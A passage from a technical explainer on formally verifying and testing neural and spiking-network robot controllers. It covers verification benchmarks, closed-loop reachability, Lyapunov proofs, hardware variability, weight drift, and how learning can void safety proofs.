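Despite this progress, neural network verification is still NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the network's size. No known method avoids this in every case.

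One of the competition's benchmarks shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one neuron is enough to represent that clause:

1 − max(0, C − A − B)

The result is 0 when A and B are false and C is true, and 1 otherwise. Further neurons detect inputs that aren't exactly 0 or 1. The finished network can produce the forbidden output only if the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

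The worst case isn't necessarily typical, though. Four tools settled all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. A robot maker therefore can't know in advance whether a proof will be quick or take impractically long, but it is often worth trying.

### Large networks and small ranges

The best tool proved every property it was given for the competition's largest network, which has 138 million parameters. We can conclude little about robots from this result, for reasons shown in the table. The table lists the best result by any single tool.

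| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered | Proved | Broken | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Pixel changes to single images | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Indoor image classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 93 | 6 | 100 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Pixel changes to single images | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | Part of the space of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 186 |
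| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Every state in a bounded space | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Drone stability | 275 | Regions around the target state | 68 | 12 | 80 |

Proofs about the largest networks cover only small changes to particular images. For the indoor classifiers, which are meant for robots, the proofs cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A distance rule has to hold in every position the robot might reach, but proofs that cover a whole space of states are limited to networks with a few thousand parameters at most.

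Perception adds a further problem, because nobody can write down the set of all images that contain a person. A manufacturer therefore cannot get the proof it would prefer, that a detector finds every person. On a cut-down version of the YOLO object detector, the best tool proved 66 of 72 narrower properties. Each property is that the detector will still find a particular object if the pixels of one image change slightly.

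A benchmark for a taxiing aircraft gets around this by placing an image generator in front of the controller. The combined network takes only four numbers: the aircraft's offset from the centre line, its heading error, and two that vary the surroundings. Nine tools proved that the controller stayed close to a simpler model in 59 of 60 cases and disproved this in the other. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they wouldn't apply to a vehicle parked on the taxiway if the generator couldn't draw one.

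The verifier can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN, the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its two developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. The organisers want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check. That would be a large improvement for a safety assessor, because a small checker is much easier to trust than a large verifier.

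Rounding is a problem here, as it is for projection layers, because many verifiers are based on exact arithmetic, while a robot's processor rounds its results. An engineer can again allow for this by using a slightly stricter limit, provided they know how large the rounding errors can get.

### Following the robot through time

Most of the proofs so far concern a single pass through a network, but a command that looks acceptable now may bring a robot too close to someone two seconds later. A closed-loop proof also covers the robot's motion. A verification tool starts with a set of possible states, works out every command the network could give in them, and calculates where the robot could be when the next command is due. It repeats this until the end of the period, then checks that none of the states the robot could reach is forbidden.

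Each round slightly over-estimates the set, and the errors feed into the next round. Suppose a robot starts up to 1 metre from its station on either side, and its controller halves the distance at each step. If p is the position, the command is −0.5p and the next position is p − 0.5p. A tool that treats the position and the command as independent ranges adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the tool's range extends 58 metres either side of the station, although the robot is within a millimetre of it.

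Better tools keep track of how the command depends on the position. One of them is CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, which was among four tools in the 2026 competition for closed-loop systems. Sasaki and colleagues report its results on 12 benchmarks, including these:

| Task | Hidden neurons | Rule | CORA's result | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 5 layers of 20 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead slows | Proved | 3.2 |
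| Quadrotor | 3 layers of 64 | Reach a height band and stay in it | Proved | 33 |
| Wheeled robot, ordinary training | 2 layers of 64 | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal in 6 s | Proved | 412 |
| Same robot, trained for verification | 2 layers of 64 | Same | Proved | 2.3 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | Obey a speed limit that tightens near the target for 40 s | No answer | 95 |

The two wheeled-robot controllers are the same size and do the same task. The second was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA proved it safe about 180 times faster than the first. A developer who wants a proof should therefore plan for it before training, which is harder for a company that buys its controller.

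The docking rule resembles the speed-and-distance rules for robot arms. Simulated runs looked stable, but the reachable set computed by the verification tool CORA "explodes over time", so CORA could neither prove nor refute the rule. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only after each side of the set of starting states was cut to 40 per cent of its length. Because there are four state variables, the proof covers about 2.6 per cent of the original set.

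The results for the aircraft example also differ when the check includes the aircraft's motion. In a related benchmark, nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and another aircraft must never come within 100 feet vertically. CORA checked four starting climb rates, each with two assumptions about how the pilot follows the advice. It proved separation in three of the eight cases and found violations in the other five.

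Neural ODEs, such as liquid networks, need similar treatment. Suppose a value starts between 0.9 and 1.1, and a tool shows that its rate of change stays between −1.2 and −0.8 per second. After half a second, the value must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. This range is twice as wide as the starting range, and a tighter bound on the rate would make it narrower.

*NNV3* (2026) describes a verifier for neural ODEs and closed-loop controllers. Its sound mode computes sets that contain every possible outcome, while its probabilistic mode uses sampling and can handle larger problems. A simple form of sampling shows how the guarantees differ. If an engineer simulates 999 runs from random starting states and records the closest that any run comes to a person, the chance that another run, drawn the same way, comes closer is at most 1 in 1,000.

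That guarantee requires no analysis of the network, but like any estimate from simulation, it covers only situations like those sampled. A sound proof would cover a child running round a corner even if no simulation had included one, provided the child's speed fell within the range the engineer had stated.

### Proving that the robot settles

A Lyapunov function can avoid errors that build up over time. It assigns every state a number V that is 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. If every step reduces V, the robot must move towards the target. For the robot that halves its distance, V = p² works because each step cuts V to a quarter of its previous value, whatever the starting position. This single calculation covers all future steps, whereas the interval method had reached 58 metres after ten steps.

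This can also limit where a robot moves. If V can only fall, a robot that starts where V is below 1 stays in that region, which in this example means within a metre of its station. An engineer can choose a region that fits inside the permitted zone.

For a neural controller, finding V is harder. Researchers working on Lyapunov-stable neural control train the controller and a suitable V, then use a verifier such as α,β-CROWN to check the condition throughout a region. The drone benchmark in the earlier table comes from this work. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 checks. Only two other tools got any right, and they found some counterexamples but did not prove that the condition held in any case, even though the network has just 275 parameters.

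The drone in that benchmark is modeled by a small neural network, trained to approximate the equations of a drone moving in two dimensions. The proof therefore covers only the approximation. To apply it to a real drone, someone would have to bound how far the drone's motion can differ from the model's, including differences caused by wind and worn propellers.

The safety certificates in the table are similar to the barrier functions that safety filters use. Verifiers checked learned certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each proof shows that the certificate respects the safety limits and that the robot never leaves the states the certificate marks as safe. Without such a proof, a filter with a learned h lacks this assurance. Such proofs are feasible for a simple vehicle, but a seven-jointed arm has many more state variables.

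### Converting a network to spikes

Developers often train a conventional network first and then convert it to a spiking one to save energy. This can reduce accuracy, as the Astrobee controller showed. In *Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*, Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a converted controller can also lose a safety property, and how to prove that it hasn't.

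Their neurons differ a little from the leaky neuron described at the start. A neuron can send a spike of size 4 or 5, not just 1, and it keeps whatever is left over. The network runs for several time steps, then issues the average of its outputs as the command. More steps usually bring the average closer to the original network's answer, but take longer.

In their small example, two inputs of 5 and 2 feed two hidden neurons. The first has weights 0.6 and 0.8, so it receives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 at every step. The second has weights −0.1 and 0.5, so it receives 0.5. Both neurons have a threshold of 1 and no leak. At the first step, the first neuron sends a spike of 4 and keeps 0.6, while the second does not spike and keeps 0.5. The output at each step is the sum of the spikes from both neurons.

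| Step | First neuron: potential → spike | Second neuron: potential → spike | Output | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 → 4 | 0.5 → 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.2 → 5 | 1.0 → 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8 → 4 | 0.5 → 0 | 4 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 5.4 → 5 | 1.0 → 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 5.0 → 5 | 0.5 → 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 4.6 → 4 | 1.0 → 1 | 5 | 5 |

The equivalent conventional network outputs 4.6 + 0.5 = 5.1. The spiking average is lower because the neurons still hold some potential. After three steps they hold 0.8 and 0.5, a total of 1.3, which averages to the missing 0.43 per step. After ten steps they would hold none, and the average would be exactly 5.1.

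If the safe range for this command were 4.8 to 5.4, the conventional network would be safe, but the spiking version would be unsafe with one step, safe with two and unsafe with three. Adding steps can therefore make a network break a rule it obeyed before, and an engineer who tested only the two-step version would not find this out.

### Turning spikes into inequalities

To cover every input at once, Gupta and colleagues describe the network as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For one neuron at one time step, they first combine the old potential P with the new input S:

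z = λP + S

Here λ is the share of the potential that remains after the leak, so λ = 1 means no leak. S is the weighted input divided by the threshold, so the neuron fires whenever z reaches 1. The spike A is z rounded down to a whole number, or 0 if z is negative. The new potential is z − A.

Neither "or 0 if negative" nor "rounded down" is a linear formula. To express the first, they add a variable x, a switch q that must be 0 or 1, and a very large number M:

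z ≤ x ≤ z + Mq and 0 ≤ x ≤ M(1 − q)

With q = 0, the first condition forces x to equal z. With q = 1, the second forces x to be 0. If z is 4.6, setting q to 1 would require x to be both 0 and at least 4.6, so the solver has to choose q = 0 and x = 4.6. Two more inequalities round x down:

A ≤ x ≤ A + 1 − ε

A must be a whole number and ε is tiny, so for x = 4.6 the only value that fits is A = 4. This leaves a potential of 0.6, as in the table.

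The engineer writes these conditions for every neuron at every step, along with the permitted range of inputs. The engineer then adds a last condition, that the output is at or beyond the safe limit. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the conditions, those values describe an input that breaks the rule. If it shows that no such values exist, the rule holds for every input in the range. A second query checks the other end of the safe range.

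Solving these programs is slow, so the method runs faster checks first. It rules out step counts at which the spiking network copies the original too poorly, then runs random simulations. Only a network that passes both checks goes to the solver. The control period limits the number of steps. If a command is due every 50 milliseconds and each step takes 2 milliseconds, the network can run for at most 25 steps.

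### Accurate but unsafe

Gupta and colleagues tested five controllers from earlier closed-loop competitions. They took the safe range for each controller from the outputs of the original conventional network.

| Controller | Hidden layers | Most steps permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear inverted pendulum | 1 layer of 10 neurons | 25 | Proved safe at 10 steps |
| Double pendulum | 2 layers of 25 | 25 | Proved safe at 6 steps |
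| Single pendulum | 2 layers of 25 | 20 | Unsafe at every setting from 4 to 20 |
| Cruise control, smaller | 3 layers of 20 | 5 | Unsafe at 3, 4 and 5 |
| Cruise control, larger | 5 layers | 5 | Unsafe at 3, 4 and 5 |

The settings missing from the last three rows had already failed the accuracy target, so those three controllers had no permitted setting that was both accurate enough and safe.

A controller can meet its accuracy target and still be unsafe, as a preliminary test on the double pendulum showed. The target was a mean squared error of at most 0.4. With three steps, the two outputs met it with errors of 0.36 and 0.07, but the controller still went outside its safe range. With four steps, it was safe. The table lists six steps because it uses a stricter target of 0.1. The average error can be small even when a few inputs produce a large one, just as a robot trained to limit its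 average number of violations can still commit some.

In the larger cruise controller, going from three steps to five cut the mean squared error from 0.0007 to 0.0002, but the network's outputs went further beyond the safe range at both ends. At the upper end, the overshoot doubled from 0.03 to 0.06, so a developer who watched only the error would have concluded that the controller was improving when it was becoming less safe.

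Random simulation with 500 inputs was enough to expose all three unsafe controllers. For these controllers, the solver measured how far the outputs could stray. The single pendulum's output could go 0.25 beyond the limit at four steps and 0.014 beyond it at 19. Finding a violation took little computing, and the proofs for the two smallest cases that succeeded took under four seconds. Establishing the exact output range of a network that had failed took the most computing.

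For the single pendulum, the whole procedure took 0.19 seconds at four steps and 4,298 seconds at 17. The network has 50 hidden neurons, and each adds a switch and a whole-number variable at every step. Going from four steps to 17 therefore raised the number of each from 200 to 850, about four times as many, while the running time grew about 23,000 times. For one setting of the larger cruise controller, the procedure ran for more than six and a half hours. These times are from an ordinary computer with a 1.3-gigahertz processor. A faster machine would shorten them, but they would still grow in the same way as steps were added.

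### From one command to a moving robot

These proofs cover a single command and leave out the robot's motion, so they can't show that a pendulum stays upright or that a car keeps its distance. Gupta and colleagues plan to address the closed loop next.

The encoding also starts every neuron at zero potential, which suits a controller that clears its neurons before each command. But the flapping-wing robot's network carries its potentials over from one command to the next, so a proof for it would have to cover every combination of starting potentials the neurons could hold. The robot's two networks also take up around 65,000 values, far more than any of the five test controllers.

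In 2023, Ankit Pradhan and colleagues modelled a spiking controller together with the machine it controlled, using timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. According to Gupta and colleagues, the method's developers acknowledged that it didn't scale and suggested statistical checks instead.

A more recent result approaches the problem through stability theory. In *Robust stabilization with spiking neuronal communication* (2026), spikes carry the sensor measurements to the controller, which works with an estimate ŷ reconstructed from them:

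dx_c/dt = f_c(x_c, ŷ), u = h_c(x_c, ŷ)

Here x_c is the controller's internal state and u is its command. The estimate always differs somewhat from the true measurement, because a spike shows only that a neuron has crossed its threshold. The analysis treats the machine's motion and the spikes together, and aims to guarantee that the whole system still settles near its target, at a distance that depends on the disturbances and the spiking neurons' settings. But the controller is a general set of equations that an engineer supplies, so the result doesn't directly cover a trained spiking network that chooses the commands itself.

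### Circuits of a few neurons

Other researchers have proved properties of very small spiking circuits, mainly to understand the brain. Their work matters here because engineers build rhythm generators and action selectors from similar parts.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) models neurons whose probability of firing rises with their potential. It translates a circuit of these neurons into a Markov chain, a list of states with the probability of moving from each to the next. The program PRISM then calculates how likely the circuit is to satisfy a formula such as "neuron 2 eventually stays silent for good".

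For a circuit in which two neurons suppress each other, the model checker PRISM took 0.37 seconds to find a probability of 1 that the second neuron falls permanently silent while the first keeps firing. With a constant input, the second neuron was always silent after the first 100 steps.

The "contracts" in the title are guarantees of the form "if the inputs meet this condition, the circuit's output will meet that one". An engineer could verify each small circuit once and then combine the guarantees to cover a large network. For now, Yao and colleagues write their requirements directly as formulas for PRISM, and combining the guarantees remains a goal.

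The number of states to check multiplies with each neuron added to a network. In the model that Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026) use in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, a neuron's potential can take 1,001 values, so two neurons have about a million combinations of potentials and four have about a trillion. They say that exact checking becomes intractable beyond "a handful of neurons", so they shrink the model by rounding connection weights between −100 and 100 to whole numbers between −3 and 3. This cuts the number of states about 17-fold per neuron, or roughly 1.4 million-fold for five neurons.

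Rounding the weights and thresholds can change whether a neuron fires. A single input of weight 80 should trigger a neuron whose threshold is 80, but after rounding, the weight is 2 and the threshold is 3, so the neuron stays silent. Two inputs of weight 50 shouldn't trigger a neuron whose threshold is 120, but after rounding they do. Zandian Jazi and colleagues prove that such errors occur only within a known distance of the threshold. Rounding finely enough to eliminate them would also eliminate the saving. A property proved for the rounded circuit may therefore fail in the original, and a safety engineer would have to check the borderline cases separately.

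In *Modelling and Verifying Neuronal Archetypes in Rocq*, Bahrami, Zucchini and colleagues (2025) prove properties of six basic circuits without counting states. They wrote the proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step. The proofs hold for inputs of any length and for any weights that satisfy stated conditions. One circuit is again a pair of neurons that suppress each other, which they link to the rhythm generators behind walking.

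The theorem gives the conditions under which one neuron silences another when both receive constant input. The first neuron must reach its threshold even while the second suppresses it. The second must be able to fire alone, but its total input must be zero or less when the first is active. Under these conditions, the first neuron fires at every step and the second fires only once.

This matters for the if-then rules in spiking neurons described earlier, where "stop" might lose to "advance". Suppose the first neuron stands for "stop" and the second for "advance", and both have a threshold of 0.5. The stop neuron receives 1 from its own input and −0.4 from the advance neuron, a total of 0.6. The advance neuron receives 0.6 from its own input and −0.8 from the stop neuron, a total of −0.2. These weights meet the conditions, so "stop" wins.

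The theorem assumes that both inputs are on from the start, but on a robot, "advance" would normally be active before anyone asks it to stop. Suppose each neuron keeps half its potential from step to step. While the robot advances, suppression drives the stop neuron's potential down to −0.8. When the stop signal arrives, the potential rises only to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is below the threshold. It reaches 0.7 at the next step, so "stop" wins one step late. If the neurons kept 90 per cent of their potential, "stop" would win five steps late. An engineer could prove a limit on this delay in the same way, but only after noticing that the original theorem doesn't cover it.

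### Whether the property is the rule

Someone has to write the rule as a formula before a verifier can check a controller against it. For the two-neuron network, it has been fully proved that the approach speed is 0 whenever the distance d is 0.5 metres or less. But the 0.5-metre figure isn't in the Machinery Regulation, and by the ISO formula a moving arm may need almost three times that distance.

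The formula can also omit part of the danger. The two-neuron network limits only the robot's speed towards a person, so the proof would still hold if the robot swung a metal tray sideways into someone's head.

In the spiking experiments, Gupta and colleagues assumed that the original network was safe and required the spiking version to stay within its range of outputs, rather than obey a written rule. If the original was dangerous, the proof does not remove the danger. If it was more cautious than necessary, a controller that fails the check may be harmless, so their procedure lets the developer examine the wider range and accept it. For the single pendulum at 19 steps, the developer must know enough about the pendulum to decide whether exceeding the original range by 0.014 matters.

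Rules that call for judgement are harder to express as a formula. Given a suitable model of a robot's software, a verifier could prove that the robot deletes every recording within 30 days, but not that it records only what is necessary.

The property has the practical advantage of being short. An assessor can learn little from thousands of weights, but can read "v = 0 for every d from 0 to 0.5" and ask where the 0.5 came from. This question is necessary because the verifier would also have proved the property with 0.05 if someone had typed that by mistake.

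## How predictable is the controller once it is running, and if it keeps learning?

A proof about the two-neuron controller holds only while the robot in the hospital computes the function the verifier checked. The hardware may give different outputs for the same sensor reading. A slightly different reading, or a heavier load, may produce very different behaviour. The controller may also change after testing because it learns or its memory fades. Any of these problems can occur without the others.

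### The same input twice

A frozen conventional network on an ordinary processor returns the same command for the same inputs, provided the processor adds numbers in the same order. The order matters because computers round each sum. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) is 0.6. This difference would barely change a conventional network's output, but a spiking neuron that fires only above 0.6 would fire in the first case and not the second. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) gives this as the main reason for small differences between its simulators.

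Digital neuromorphic chips can avoid the problem by calculating in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Brian2Loihi* (2021) presents a software emulator of Intel's Loihi chip. In a test with 500 neurons and random input, the chip and the emulator produced the same spikes at every time step. An engineer could therefore test such a network on a desktop computer and expect the chip to behave the same way.

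That works only with an exact emulator. *Robust trajectory generation for robotic control on the neuromorphic research chip Loihi* (2020) describes moving a network from a general-purpose simulator to the chip. With the same weights, its neurons fired about 11 per cent more often on Loihi, although the overall pattern of activity survived. Digital hardware can also lose spikes when it runs short of time. In *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), a digital machine called SpiNNaker lost between 0.76 and 2.98 per cent of the signals between neurons while running in real time. The average activity still agreed well with that of a slower simulator. That is accurate enough for studying the cortex, but a stop command might depend on a few particular spikes.

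Analog chips vary much more, because they use electric currents to stand for the neurons' potentials and no two transistors are made exactly alike. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (Mehta, AlKilany and colleagues, 2026) puts the variation between neurons and between synapses on one such chip, the DYNAP-SE, at up to 20 per cent of the average. *Robust neuromorphic coupled oscillators for adaptive pacemakers* reports time constants of 30 ± 4 milliseconds across 256 synapses on one core of the same chip. *Supervised training of spiking neural networks for robust deployment* adds that the variation grows with the value the engineer sets.

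Two robots with identical weights on analog chips would therefore behave somewhat differently, so testing one wouldn't fully cover the other. *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024) describes calibrating the neurons on each chip separately for a navigation system modelled on insect brains.

Manufacturing differences mostly stay constant, so they don't by themselves stop a chip from repeating its behavior, but electrical noise and temperature changes prevent exact repetition. *The effect of heterogeneity on decorrelation mechanisms in spiking neural networks* (2014) reports an experiment that sent the same recorded spikes to neurons on an analog chip 25 times. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match between trials, the neurons' potentials scored 0.96 but their spikes only 0.72, because a tiny difference in potential can determine whether a neuron fires. An inspector who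 replayed a robot's logged inputs on such a chip might not get the original decision.

*Reliability of Event Timing in Silicon Neurons* (2021) is more optimistic and argues that analog circuits, like biological neurons, can produce reliable events from unreliable parts. Engineers have several ways of helping them do so:

- Calibration reduced the spread of firing rates on the 2014 chip from 35.1 to 0.9 spikes per second.
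- For a motor controller, *Adaptive motor control and learning in a spiking neural network* (2018) describes measuring the neurons on a chip and choosing ones that behave alike.
- *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses ten neurons to do the work of one. If their errors are independent, this cuts a 20 per cent variation to about 6 per cent (20 / √10), but a DYNAP-SE with 1,024 neurons then has room for only 102 units.
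- In simulations for *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems* (2025), larger currents brought the variation in firing rate down to 9 per cent. They also use more energy, and low energy use is the main reason to choose an analog chip.

The spiking flight controllers described earlier run on digital microcontrollers, so none of this variation affects them.

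### Slightly different conditions

A controller can be repeatable and still react badly to a small change in its surroundings. El Filali and colleagues flew their butterfly-like robot five times indoors, and its pitch error averaged 6.3 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees across flight segments. They have not yet tested it in gusts or outdoors.

The robot's heading error can also grow during a flight even if the network's weights stay fixed, which is hard to notice on short flights. The robot estimates its heading by adding up the turning rates that its spiking network predicts. If those predictions were off by a constant 0.1 degrees per second, the heading would be off by 1.4 degrees after 14 seconds, the longest flight segment in the training data, and by 60 degrees after ten minutes.

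*Compact and Energy-Efficient Memristive Spiking Neuromorphic Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Tasks* (2026) reports that a simulated spiking controller kept tracking its moving target when the circuit's components varied. The evidence is two representative groups of runs, which can't establish a failure rate. Kaczmarek's test included shifted spikes but combined them with other faults, so it can't isolate the harm the shifts did.

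Changing the load can have a large effect. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, simulated a two-jointed arm with a classical controller that adapts to its load. They then added a learned correction and a safety filter based on a learned Lyapunov function. The table shows the average tracking error in radians under normal friction.

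| Payload (kg) | Classical controller | With correction and filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 22.103 |
| 0.4 | 0.416 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 0.518 | 0.637 |
| 1.5 | 0.689 | 0.879 |

With a payload of 0.4 kilograms, the learned parts more than halved the error. With an empty gripper, the error was equivalent to about three and a half full turns of a joint, even though training had included this condition. When the gripper was empty and friction was five times as high, the error was only 0.584.

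Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace the failure partly to the safety filter itself. The filter corrects a proposed torque by

correction = (amount by which the torque breaks the condition) / ‖b‖

where b measures how strongly the motors can influence the Lyapunov function. If the torque breaks the condition by 0.001 and ‖b‖ is 0.1, the correction is a harmless 0.01 newton-metres. If ‖b‖ is 0.0001, the correction is 10 newton-metres, as large as the biggest correction the learned controller may make. Switching the filter off when ‖b‖ is very small reduced the instability but didn't remove it. A manufacturer who had tested this arm only at 0.4 kilograms would have concluded that the new design was clearly better.

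### Frozen weights that fade

Some analog chips store each weight as a physical quantity, such as trapped electric charge, that slowly changes by itself. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) measured memory cells 10, 30 and 60 days after programming them, and used the measurements to model two image classifiers. One remedy for the drift recalibrates the network's internal averages on a set of sample images, and the other also adjusts the voltage that reads the cells. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

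| Days | VGG-10, recalibrated | VGG-10, both remedies | WideResNet, recalibrated | WideResNet, both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 93.7 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 77.4 | 80.3 |
| 30 | 86.9 | 92.2 | 70.8 | 79.6 |
| 60 | 59.6 | 91.4 | 45.9 | 78.3 |

With recalibration alone, VGG-10 lost 6.8 percentage points in the first month and 27.3 in the second. An engineer who extrapolated from the first month would have badly underestimated the second month's loss.

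In *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors*, Rudge, Izzo and colleagues (2025) simulated a neural network that steers a spacecraft. Its error doubled within 48 hours on phase-change memory and grew by half on resistive memory. When a tenth of the memory devices failed, retraining reduced the error from about 0.34 to 0.086, close to the 0.07 of an undamaged network.

When a network's stored weights drift, writing the original weights back into memory restores the tested network, whereas retraining creates new weights that need their own safety test. *CiMBA* (2025), which presents a chip design for reading genomes, describes this refresh as a remedy for drift. Without it, drift reduced an ordinary network's accuracy by more than 7 per cent, but reduced the accuracy of a network designed for analog hardware by only about 2 per cent. Refreshing is the better choice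 for a robot with a safety function, although it takes energy and can't repair a broken memory cell.

### How one learned change can void a proof

Suppose the two-neuron controller has plasticity, so that the strength w of its first connection can change during use:

v = w · max(0, d − 0.5) − max(0, d − 1.3)

The manufacturer ships the robot with w = 1 and a proof that its approach speed v never exceeds 0.8 metres per second at distances d up to 3 metres. The learning rule raises w by 0.1 per cent after each quick delivery.

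| Quick deliveries | w | Speed at 3 metres (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 1.001 | 0.803 |
| 49 | 1.050 | 0.925 |
| 200 | 1.221 | 1.353 |

The robot breaks the speed limit after a single delivery. After 200, which is one day's work for the hospital robot described earlier, it moves about 70 per cent too fast. It still obeys the rule against approaching anyone within half a metre, because w multiplies zero at those distances. If learning had instead changed the constant 0.5 to 0.45, the robot would break both rules. An engineer therefore has to check each rule against the parameters that can change.

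In the interview with Michigan Tech, the first concern the engineer Hongyu An raises about robots that keep learning is this kind of drift, but An gives no measurements of it. An's team measures learning by putting robots in mazes and recording whether their routes become faster and more direct. Those tests would not detect the problem in the table, because a robot that passes closer to people and faster will often score better on both measures. Measuring drift would require repeating the same safety test every week while the robot kept working. Plastic controllers are still limited to fairly simple tasks, so there are probably few robots in regular use to test this way.

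Simulated training gives some idea of what drift could look like. While Cirrincione and Fagiolini were training their two-jointed arm, its tracking error, normally below 1 radian, jumped to 15.7 radians in the fiftieth episode. A safeguard that restores earlier weights brought the arm back within two episodes. They needed five safeguards, and leaving out any one led to failure within 10 to 40 episodes. Weekly checks would catch such a sudden change too late.

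### Freezing, bounding and re-testing

Freezing the weights at delivery is the simplest remedy. It keeps the proof valid and, on the narrower reading of "self-evolving", exempts the robot from the Machinery Regulation's extra duties. But the robot then can't learn to cope with a worn wheel or a new floor.

A network can adapt to some extent without changing its weights. Mehta and colleagues fixed the connections of a 60-neuron network on the DYNAP-SE and trained a second network to adjust the strength of whole groups of connections every 40 milliseconds. The first network's accuracy at telling a spoken "five" from a spoken "nine" rose from 71.4 to 88.6 per cent. The strengths stay within a factor of 1.3 of their starting values, so an engineer could try to prove in advance that a rule holds across that whole range. But a monitor that counts changed weights, as Kashif and colleagues propose,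 would miss these adjustments.

The same idea could allow some learning. If the hospital can accept a speed of 1.0 metre per second, the controller needs 2.5w − 1.7 ≤ 1.0, so w may rise to 1.08. The manufacturer can prove the rule for every w up to that value and have the robot reject any update that goes further. The bound has to apply to the total change since the proof, because small changes can add up even if each update is limited to 0.1 per cent, as it was for the robot in the table.

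The bounds on how far each weight can change become tighter as more weights learn. If both connections could change strength, the worst case would be a stronger first connection and a weaker second one, so each could move by only about 4.8 per cent. In a network with thousands of weights that learn, the permitted changes might be too small to be useful, and the verifier would also have to cover every combination of them.

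Re-testing allows larger changes. A robot could learn on a copy of its network during the day, test the copy in a simulator overnight and install it in the morning if it passes. A version that breaks the rule once in a thousand episodes has a 5 per cent chance of completing a 3,000-episode test without a violation. If learning produced such a version every day, about 18 would pass in a year, so frequent re-testing needs a stricter test than a single approval does.

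### What failure-free hours can show

Testing on real robots faces the same arithmetic. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After n hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Ten minutes of flawless flight would put that limit at about 18 failures per hour. To lower the limit to one failure per million hours, the robot would have to run for about three million hours, or 342 years, without a failure. If it failed once in that time, it would have to run for about 4.7 million hours in total.

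One dangerous failure per million hours is also the upper limit for performance level d in ISO 13849-1, a standard that grades the safety-related parts of machine controls from a to e. Safety functions on industrial robots commonly have to reach level d, which covers rates down to one failure per ten million hours. Manufacturers of conventional safety controls calculate the rate from the known failure rates of switches and circuits instead of waiting 342 years, and they add duplicate channels and self-checks. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the weights of a neural network.

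A thousand identical robots could collect three million hours in 125 days, provided they worked in conditions like those of later use. But if a robot learns, the count restarts whenever its weights change. If it installs a new version every day, each version can collect at most 24 hours, which supports a limit of one failure every eight hours. A thousand robots that all received the same daily update could support a limit of one failure every 8,000 hours, a rate still 125 times too high for level d. If each robot learned separately, the manufacturer couldn't pool their hours. A manufacturer who needs level d therefore has to put the safety function in a part that doesn't learn.

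### Safety layers that adapt

A fixed safety layer tolerates changes in the controller but not in the robot's body. In the earlier example, the filter kept using the old braking figure after the arm picked up a heavy load. An adaptive layer instead re-estimates how the robot moves.

Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, predict the next state ŝ after action a in state s as

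ŝ = Σ bᵢ · gᵢ(s, a)

They trained the functions g beforehand on a thousand simulated runs. In use, the layer recomputes only the coefficients b, from the robot's recent movements. It also tracks how far its predictions have been off and sets a margin Γ that should cover 98 per cent of the errors. When an obstacle is near, the layer samples several actions from the controller and, for a distance rule, scores each as

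score = predicted gap − 2Γ

If an action would leave a predicted gap of 0.30 metres and Γ is 0.05, the score is 0.20 and the layer permits the action. If the floor becomes slippery and Γ grows to 0.20, the score drops to −0.10 and the layer rejects it. When every sampled action scores below zero, the layer picks the one with the highest score, which may still be dangerous.

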